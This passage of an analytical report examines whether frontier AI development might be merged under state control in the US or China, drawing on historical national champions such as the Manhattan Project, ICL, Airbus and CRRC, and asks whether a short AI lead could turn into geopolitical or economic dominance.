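An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House postponed the signing in May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The shorter period is still long for an industry in which the typical top-ranked model since GPT-4 has held first place for about seven weeks.

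On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos or Fable models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.

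Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned on 1 July. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. One department could therefore take the world's strongest public model off the market by sending a letter.

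That summer OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the voluntary framework as a licensing system in practice. The administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In June, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had warned that the order relied on broad presidential discretion and bypassed the normal rulemaking process.

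On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a security matter. But a task force can coordinate agencies without owning or running a lab.

### Several labs under one authority

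None of these steps merged any labs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI kept their own researchers and models and continued to compete for customers. But increasingly, the same officials could delay or restrict their releases.

Shared oversight of this kind can still affect which lab leads. The government's letter arrived three days after Fable 5 took first place on the ECI, and it left OpenAI with the best model on the market until 1 July. When the best two models are less than a point apart, officials who review one lab's model faster than another's may decide who is ahead, even if they favour neither lab.

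The arrangement also weakens one benefit of having several labs. Hadshar and Davidson value independent labs partly because they can expose wrongdoing by one another or by the government. A lab that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may be less willing to do that. So the United States could keep five developers and still lose some of their independence.

### What might lead to a merger, and what stands in the way

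A security crisis is the most likely cause of a government-led merger. If China stole a leading model, or criminals used one to shut down a power grid, Congress might accept measures it would otherwise reject. Even then, lawmakers would probably first consider building a secure facility for each lab, which would be a smaller step than a merger.

A close Chinese rival would strengthen the argument for pooling chips, but it would also make a long reorganisation more dangerous. With a lead of about seven months, the United States could lose first place while its labs were still merging.

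The government might also acquire a lab by rescuing it. A sharp fall in demand could leave Anthropic or another lab unable to pay for the compute it has ordered. In 2009 the government rescued General Motors in exchange for about 60% of the company. It also rescued Chrysler, but kept the two companies separate, and it had sold its last General Motors shares by the end of 2013. A rescue could therefore bring public ownership without reducing the number of labs, and might prevent a competitor from disappearing.

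Courts would slow any merger that the labs opposed. Shareholders could demand full payment, and the labs could argue that the government was forcing them to change what their models express. Nobody knows whether that argument would succeed. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech but wants any licensing system to protect them in case they do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. So even if the government took over the largest labs, it might not be able to stop other American developers from releasing their own models.

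Researchers may be a harder problem than courts, because the government can't make a lab's staff stay after buying it. Some would object to working on weapons, and many would have trouble getting a security clearance, which normally requires American citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. If a secret project excluded most foreign researchers, the loss of talent could outweigh the gain in chips. Researchers who left could start new companies or join Chinese ones.

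The government also has less need for a merger than it did when Aschenbrenner made his forecast. It can test models early, buy from several labs, and stop a release with an export-control letter, while investors and customers pay for the research. A president who wanted control of AI could get much of it this way without persuading Congress to spend a trillion dollars.

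## What has happened when states merged their technology companies?

Governments have combined technology companies or laboratories before, with mixed results. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb, Airbus eventually overtook Boeing, and China's CRRC is the world's largest train maker. But ICL, Britain's state-backed computer maker, never caught up with its American rival and was eventually taken over by a Japanese company. Unlike frontier AI, the successful projects had technical goals that stayed the same for years. China ordered its train makers to merge in 2015 but has so far left its AI labs to compete.

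### The Manhattan Project: one command, several methods

The Manhattan Project combined scientists, industry and the military (Fehner and Gosling, 2012, *The Manhattan Project*), but it did not merge any companies. Committees handled uranium research from October 1939 (American Institute of Physics, *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*). The US Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. DuPont built plutonium reactors in Washington State, Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and took just under three years, according to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*.

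Groves could not tell which way of making bomb material would work, so he funded several at once. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) treats the Manhattan Project as a leading case of this method. The method proved useful in July 1944, when Los Alamos concluded that its planned plutonium bomb would go off too early and fizzle. Within weeks, the laboratory reorganised around implosion, a different design that a small group had been studying since 1943.

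The Manhattan Project had a single customer that would pay almost anything, and a test in the desert could show whether it had succeeded. The United States then had the only atomic bombs for four years. The Soviet Union ended that monopoly in 1949 with a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which it built with the help of spies.

### ICL: too small and tied to two designs

British computer makers had been combining for years under pressure from IBM, the American market leader. Between 1959 and 1968 one of them, ICT, absorbed the main computer businesses of seven other firms, according to Our Computer Heritage. The government arranged the last merger, with English Electric's computer division. The new company, ICL, had 35,000 employees and was the largest computer firm outside the United States, according to *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British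 manufacturing* (2019).

Tony Benn, the technology minister, told Parliament that the merger was needed because American companies could spread their research costs over a huge home market, and he thought British companies were too small to compete separately (Hansard, 1968). The government would buy 10.5% of ICL for £3.5 million and provide up to £13.5 million for research over four years, if the company also raised its own research spending. Public bodies already favoured British-made computers where they could.

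After the merger, ICL was still far smaller than IBM. Benn expected ICL to export £26 million that year, about a quarter of its business, which implies total sales of around £100 million, or $250 million at the time. IBM's revenue in 1968 was $6.9 billion, more than 25 times as much.

ICL also inherited two ranges of computers that worked very differently. Benn did not want to abandon either group of customers, so the company had to keep making and servicing both ranges while it designed a new one that could take over work from either. The new range did not appear until 1974, four years after IBM had replaced its own. ICL nearly ran out of money in 1981 and survived on government loan guarantees. Fujitsu of Japan bought 80% of it in 1990, according to the Archives of IT.

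The merger may not be what ruined ICL. General Electric and RCA were both much larger and no government had merged them, yet they gave up making mainframe computers in 1970 and 1971. Japan is a better comparison. In 1971 its trade ministry grouped six computer makers into three pairs, subsidised their research and left the pairs to compete. By the end of the decade Fujitsu, one of the six, was selling more computers in Japan than IBM was. Japan also protected its market far more than Britain did, so competition between the pairs doesn't fully explain Fujitsu's success.

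### Airbus: governments that could wait

Airbus began in December 1970 as a partnership between a group of West German companies and Aérospatiale, which the French state had just formed by merging its own aircraft makers. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. The partners remained separate companies, and each built its own sections of the aircraft. Their governments lent them much of the money for development, which they were to repay from sales.

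The partners agreed to fill a specific gap in the market by building a wide-body airliner with only two engines. Their A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus then took almost no orders for more than a year. In 1977 it lent four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines of the United States for six months, and Eastern ordered 23 the next year. Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

A fixed goal and patient governments were not enough for commercial success. Britain and France had also built Concorde together, and it met its goal of carrying passengers faster than sound, but only their national airlines flew it in regular service. Airbus had to win over foreign airlines that could buy from Boeing, so it learned early whether it was building the right aircraft.

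Joint ventures can keep old divisions for decades. In 2006 Airbus repeatedly delayed its A380, partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of the same design software, so the wiring did not fit.

### CRRC: one owner, two trains

In 2000 the Chinese government split its state train maker into two companies, CSR and CNR, so that they would compete. They later undercut each other for orders abroad, including in Turkey and Argentina. The government controlled both, so it could decide to merge them again. CSR issued new shares in exchange for CNR's, and the merged company began trading as CRRC in June 2015.

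CRRC leads the world in train sales, but CSR and CNR, the two companies that merged to form it, were already among the largest train makers, so the merger did not create that lead. Around nine-tenths of CRRC's revenue comes from China, where the state railway buys most of its trains. Even after the merger, CRRC kept two designs. The Fuxing high-speed trains that entered service in 2017 came in two versions, one from a former CSR factory and one from a former CNR factory, both built to a common standard that the railway had set.

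The merger also encouraged imitation. Siemens and Alstom pointed to CRRC when they tried to combine their train businesses, but the European Commission blocked the deal in 2019. The Commission thought CRRC was unlikely to become a serious competitor in Europe soon.

### Why some champions succeeded

| | Technical goal | Guaranteed demand | Competition for exports | Rival designs inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
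| Manhattan Project | Fixed | Complete | None | Yes, as alternatives |
| ICL | Moved whenever IBM did | Partial | Strong | Yes, but each had customers to support |
| Airbus | Fixed for each aircraft | Little | Strong | Few, though Boeing was a rival outside |
| CRRC | Fixed by the railway | Nearly complete at home | Limited | Yes, to a common standard |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they contradict some simple rules. Guaranteed demand alone did not decide the outcome, since Airbus succeeded with little of it and ICL failed with some. Rival designs benefit a merged organisation only if it is free to abandon them. Two designs helped Groves because he could drop whichever one failed, but they hurt ICL because it could drop neither.

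ICL differed from the others most clearly in how quickly its target changed. An airliner can sell for decades, and the physics of the bomb did not change while Groves was building factories, but IBM had already moved to newer computers by the time ICL combined its two product ranges.

### China's "national team"

China's first policy for AI companies gave them separate fields. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech and language. It added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019), from a Stanford University project, each company got official backing and access to public resources, such as medical data for Tencent or roads for Baidu's test cars. In return, it had to open a platform of data and software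 to smaller companies.

The government did not enforce the boundaries between fields, although the policy looks like a plan for a monopoly in each one. By August 2019 the government had named 15 companies, and many were competing in one another's fields. Another ministry planned to support up to three companies in each of 17 areas, according to South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*.

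The national team was a poor guide to who would lead in language models. Of the four Chinese developers in the June 2026 scores, only Alibaba was on it. Z.ai was a new start-up in 2019, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. If the government had merged its chosen companies in 2019, the merged company would have focused on cameras, speech and self-driving cars.

### How the state steers chips, compute and capital

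Beijing now concentrates on the infrastructure every developer needs. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, quotes the official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Since 2022 the state has encouraged companies to build data centres in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. It plans power stations and transmission lines together with the data centres.

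The results have been uneven, with underused data centres followed within a few years by a shortage of computing power. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that many data centres ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity after the building boom of 2023, and that companies scrapped more than 100 projects. Yet in the first quarter of 2026, demand for domestic AI computing power grew 417% from a year earlier, while supply grew 128%. The shortage forced Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba to pause or limit new subscriptions between April and July, according to Caixin Global's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026).

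The government also presses state-linked data centres to buy Chinese chips. Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* (2026) reports that domestic makers had nearly 41% of the Chinese market for AI servers in 2025. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors (Fortune, 2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts Chinese data-centre chips five to ten years behind Nvidia's. Policies that help Chinese chip makers can therefore slow down Chinese AI labs.

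State money follows the same pattern, with the state much closer to owning the supply of chips than to owning the labs. State funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provided 47% and banks, mostly state-owned, another 14%, according to the Chinese news report *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (凤凰网, 2026).

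### At least six serious developers, with $11 billion between them

China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, according to Wang. Epoch AI's October 2026 study focused on six leading companies. Rhodium adds the video company Kuaishou, and Wang also names Tencent and StepFun among those with customers abroad, which brings the count to nine. Three big companies from other parts of the technology industry are also entering the race, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

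The Chinese developers' AI revenues are small. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports Epoch's estimates that ByteDance earns about $4 billion a year from AI, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to their models and leave out other AI business.

Open weights are one reason for the low revenue. Other companies began hosting GLM-5.3 Flash within hours after Z.ai released the weights in August. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

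The six companies' combined revenue of $11 billion is less than half of the $25 billion that OpenAI may be spending on research compute this year. That gap is the best commercial argument for merging them, but pooling their revenue would not close it. Investors are filling the gap for now. By Rhodium's count, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025.

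### Is Beijing merging its labs?

No state-ordered merger of leading Chinese AI labs had become public by December 2026. Beijing uses mergers to ease price wars in other industries. In August, Xinhua reported that the market regulator had published six model cases, including one solar company's takeover of another, which the regulator expected to reduce wasteful competition. The other cases ranged from online audio to coal transport, and none combined AI developers.

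Chinese AI developers have fought price wars. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) recounts that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and that DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% two years later. In September 2026, China's top market regulator promised price inspections and cost investigations for companies that compete this way (Global Times, *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition*, 2026). But *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading developers had begun raising prices by August, which makes intervention less urgent.

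It is harder to say whether Beijing prefers competition or just can't stop it. Wang thinks the government tolerates the waste because low prices spread AI through the economy and push companies to find customers abroad, as happened with electric cars. Lin thinks the central government is struggling to control more than 30 provincial governments, many of which finance their own AI companies. A merger between Beijing's Z.ai and Shanghai's MiniMax, for example, would leave one city's officials without a local champion.

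Both explanations are probably partly right, but they lead to different forecasts. If Beijing values competition for its results, it will keep several labs as long as they stay close to the American frontier. If provincial politics is the main obstacle to a merger, a security crisis could overcome it. Beijing has changed its mind before, when it split its train maker in two and then merged the companies into CRRC 15 years later. However, it controlled both train companies, while private shareholders own much of the leading AI labs.

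Beijing can also control the labs without merging them. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Like Washington, Beijing seems to be moving towards a system in which several labs stay separate but all need consent from the same officials.

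### What a merged AI lab would have to get right

A merged AI lab would have the Manhattan Project's resources, but its target would be more like ICL's, because there is no agreed test for when AI is finished and the methods can change while managers are still combining two organisations. Reasoning models spread from lab to lab within months, whereas ICL took six years to release its common range of computers.

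*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* distinguishes two ways to handle a problem that nobody can fully plan for. A team can change course as it learns, or an organisation can run several approaches independently and choose the best one afterwards. If each of k independent teams has a probability p of finding the next important method in a year, then:

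**chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each lab has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five labs succeeds is 67%. A merged lab with two teams has a 36% chance, unless its extra chips and staff make each team better. To match the five labs, each of its teams would need a 43% chance. The example exaggerates the benefit of separate labs, because real labs watch one another and often try the same things.

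A merged lab could keep five teams, as Groves pursued several methods. But governments often merge companies to avoid paying for the same research twice, which was one of Benn's reasons for creating ICL. The more a merged lab saves this way, the fewer alternatives it has when its main method stops working.

How much that matters depends on what developers still lack. If they already know the methods and mainly need more chips and electricity, the remaining work is mostly construction, which a single command might do well. If progress still depends on new methods, separate labs have the advantage. Kaplan's view that most recent progress came from algorithms supports keeping the labs separate.

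One possible compromise, based on CRRC, is for a single owner to pay for the chips while two teams build rival models. The state railway could specify what it wanted from a train and test both versions against that. But an AI project would have to choose between its teams using benchmarks that they could learn to game, and the losing team's researchers might leave before anyone knew whether the choice was right.

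## Could a lead in AI become dominance over other countries?

The owner of a better AI model can gain power over other countries only by turning the model into weapons, supplies that others can't do without, or a much larger economy. Most of these routes take time. The United States has led China in AI by about seven months on average, which could be enough for a damaging series of cyber attacks but is too short for the slower routes unless AI speeds up factories as well as research. If a lead did grow large enough for one side to dominate, that side would probably be a state or a group of states rather than a company.

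### Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage"

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build AI far beyond human ability could take over the world. He calls a big enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

A project could have such an advantage and not use it. If it did take over, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. Both a democratic world republic and a dictatorship would qualify. A good singleton could end arms races, but under a bad one there would be no other state to intervene or to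 take in people who wanted to leave.

Bostrom's example of an unused advantage is the American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War. The United States could have tried to conquer the world, but a nuclear war would have killed too many people, done too much economic damage and been too hard to justify morally. The attempt might also have failed. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader points out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany.

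### How large a lead would be enough?

Bostrom's answer depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. If the transition took days, almost any leader would finish before the next project started, but many projects would go through it together if it took decades.

Davidson and colleagues think a transition of days is now very unlikely, because compute is limited and new models take months to train. Even under very aggressive assumptions, they estimate a transition of months. If the transition takes months, a seven-month lead could matter a great deal, while a lead of a few weeks would matter much less.

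The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest section of Grace's summary, doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. He argues that a group with better technology does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its small size, and that it can usually earn more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need a roughly 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete everyone else. AI companies have since become much larger, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $81 billion in October would have to grow about 1,200-fold to equal world output of roughly $100 trillion.

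A lead in AI may not need a sudden jump to become dominance. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) starts from the claim that a lead of around 30 years could let one nation dominate others during the Industrial Revolution. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast as it did then, a three-year lead would be worth as much. At 100 times, a lead of about four months would be enough. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten times as fast, and Kokotajlo later concluded that one of its key steps was flawed. The conversion is still useful for estimating how fast technology would have to advance for a given lead to matter as much. For a seven-month lead, the answer is about 50 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

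### Military and cyber superiority

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz mentions drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyber weapons as possibilities, and thinks sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence.

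Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into dominance over other countries, because a country needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. If a rival has 200 missile launchers and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each launcher, and it would have to trust that figure without ever having tried the attack. AI might help find submarines or disrupt the rival's chain of command, but someone would still have to build the sensors, drones and interceptors.

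Cyber attacks need much less equipment, and an AI lead of only months can make them much more effective. In July's British and American tests, the best American models were far ahead of China's Kimi K3 at attacking a browser. This advantage doesn't last, since victims repair the flaws and followers' models improve. Cyber attacks also can't hold territory or stop a missile. A country with a short cyber lead might use it most effectively by sabotaging its rival's AI development, which would make the lead longer.

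### Control of what others need

A country could also gain power by supplying something that others can't replace. If AI could do most mental work, other countries might come to depend on imported AI as they now depend on imported oil, and the supplier could threaten to cut them off.

How serious that threat is depends on how far behind the next-best supplier is. A country that lost access to American models today could switch to Chinese models about seven months behind, which would set back some users but would hardly be a reason to surrender. If the best alternative were several years behind, the threat would be far more serious.

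Competition between AI companies in the leading country also reduces that country's power over others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of American AI directing workers in German factories. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. If several American companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains instead. So a merger of the American labs would increase American power abroad even if it didn't improve their models.

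Chips take much longer to replace than models. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses ranges of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. But no country controls the whole supply chain. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so it can withhold chips effectively only with its allies' help. Those allies could also withhold parts from the United States.

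### Growing faster than everyone else

The third route requires no attack or threat. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same shares of the world economy. If country A produces 60 and country B produces 40, and both grow by 3% a year, A will produce about 146 and B about 97 after 30 years. A's share will still be 60%.

Forethought considers what would happen if growth became faster as an economy got larger. Let Y be a country's output, Y₀ its output at the start, and k a constant:

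**growth rate = k × Y, which gives Y after t years = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

With k at 0.0005, A starts out growing by 3% a year and B by 2%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A few months later the formula makes A's output infinite, so some physical limit would have to slow its growth before then. Growth might accelerate like this because AI and robots would let a country turn output into more workers. Today a country can invest in more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them.

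Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration. Using a growth model, RAND estimates that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. If only the United States got that boost, its share of world output would take about 29 years to rise from 25% to 50%.

### Why an early start might not be enough

In Forethought's argument, the important threshold is half of world output. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones, so the countries that produce the other 75% of world output could outgrow the United States by trading with one another. But the American share might rise during the transition, as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise could take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

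A leader that cut itself off from trade in trying to dominate would also lose a lot, since no country makes everything it needs. But the faster its economy grew, the sooner it would recover and the less it would sacrifice. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy growing by 3% a year would need 37 years to recover, but one that doubled every year would need only 19 months.

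Forethought considers the spread of technology a stronger objection. Other countries could copy the leader's inventions, for example by taking apart its robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many of its companies' profitable sales abroad. Much of the new technology would come from foreign factories anyway, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States.

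Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that outgrows authoritarian countries by extending today's chip export controls. Even then, others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests the leader could prevent this by first claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials, which is the most speculative part of the argument.

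### Simulating a head start

Sytsma tested the economic argument with thousands of simulated contests between two blocs. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months in technology, AI use and hardware. The head start then fades, and the outcome depends on how strongly wider use and extra income feed back into better AI and more chips.

A lead can grow in this model even if AI doesn't improve itself. Suppose that a lead in technology would fade by 20% a year on its own, and so would a lead in the use of AI. Let ρ be how strongly better technology increases use, and β how strongly use improves technology. If there is enough hardware, the lead grows when:

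**β × ρ > 0.2 × 0.2**

The blocs converged in about 20% of the simulations, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. A longer head start mostly made dominance more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one. Technology leads were self-reinforcing in 96% of all the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it.

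These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on an assumed range for how fast a technology lead grows or fades by itself. Sytsma drew that yearly rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made the lead self-reinforcing in more than 60% of runs. The ECI record since 2024 shows no sign of such strong self-reinforcement, though most of it predates any large effect from automated research. The more reliable result is that the strength of feedback matters more than the length of the head start.

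### Software, chips and factories favour different countries

A country could lead in AI software but fall behind in industry. Davidson and colleagues describe feedback loops in software, chip design and chip factories, each of which would give power to different groups.

| What AI improves | Delay in each round | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for later improvements | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
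| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | The same owners, along with chip suppliers in allied countries |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Countries with strong industry and permissive rules, possibly including China and the Gulf states |

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the last of these loops could spread to the whole economy. Robots would mine materials, assemble more robots and build factories and power plants, so a shortage of human workers would no longer limit growth. This expansion would probably start slowly, because people would have to build the first capable robots. In early 2025, Forethought compared general-purpose robots' dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person.

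Land, energy and raw materials could still hold growth back, according to a technical note from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The note also explains that countries where labour costs more for the same work should automate first, because a business replaces a worker once a machine can do the job more cheaply. If the cost of machines fell by 20% a year, a country with half the labour costs would reach that point about three years later.

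A short lead in software would matter little in such an industrial race. Forethought estimates that physical capital might double about once a year after AI reaches human level. At that pace, a seven-month head start would give a country 1.5 times the industry it would otherwise have had, so a rival that began with twice as many factories would still be ahead.

### What other countries could do

A leader would need time to turn its AI into power, and other countries would notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states could demand access to the leader's model by threatening war, and that the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan could do so by threatening to withhold essential chip-making parts. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model.

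In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter thinks even a small nation could do it with a big enough head start in AI ("Years definitely, months maybe"), provided other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Those countries would have strong reasons to do one or the other.

Sytsma found that follower countries gained much more by acting while the income gap was small. They could still delay or avoid dominance that came from the gradual build-up of hardware and experience, but they could do little once AI was rapidly improving itself. Countries that wait for clear proof of a threat may therefore act too late, and that risk gives them a reason to overreact to a temporary lead.

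The leader could reduce that danger by sharing the benefits and credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. Selling them access to its AI would also reduce the danger, but it would help them catch up.

### Comparing the leads needed with the leads so far

The table gives rough estimates of the lead each route would need and how long it would take to work. The first two rows are the most uncertain.

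| Route | Lead needed | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Months | Days to months |
| Disarming a nuclear power | Probably years at today's pace | Years, to build and test the weapons |
| Withholding AI models | Much more than the seven months by which Chinese models trail | Almost immediate |
| Withholding chips | Years, in know-how and factories | Months or years, since existing chips keep working |
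| Faster growth | 3 to 24 months in Sytsma's runs, if the lead then feeds on itself | About ten years to a hundredfold gap |

The American lead over China has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. That is long enough to gain dominance through cyber attacks, and through growth if feedback is much stronger than it has been so far. Leads between companies are shorter. OpenAI's averaged less than two months in 2025. Counting unreleased models might add a few months to either lead.

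Automated research could extend a leader's advantage by packing several years of AI progress into a few months. But the lead would grow first in software, and most routes to dominance also require weapons, chips or factories. The leader would have to build those unusually fast, or persuade others to build them, before its rivals' software caught up.

### Would the winner be a company or a state?

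A company would have an especially hard time building enough physical capital to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its factories and robots doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world in nine months. If they doubled once a year, it would need almost nine years, even if nobody else grew. Forethought considers a company overtaking the world unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and later raised its estimate because AI might be far above human level by the time the company started building.

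*AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build human-level AI could become a world government in practice, because whoever ran the project would decide whose orders the AI obeyed. A company is the least likely to get that far, because its government would probably step in long before then. The government has an army, can watch what the company is doing and can take control by force. In June 2026, a letter was enough to make Anthropic switch off its best models.

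A company's best chance of dominance would be a breakthrough that nobody else noticed. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks one company is more likely to find a crucial algorithm than to acquire most of the world's computing power. If algorithms are widely known, power depends more on chips, which are easier for governments to control and tend to go to those who are already rich and powerful.

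The company could still hold power under state control. A government that relied on one lab's AI to run its army and offices might find it hard to overrule the people who controlled that AI. A small group could also seize power, as Hadshar and Davidson fear, because it would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate.

If one project is going to become that powerful, Forethought would therefore prefer that a coalition of democracies run it rather than a single government. Members could resist any one of them that turned authoritarian. Forethought suggests making the coalition temporary and fixing voting shares so that no country could gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. But a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would also be harder for outsiders to stop.
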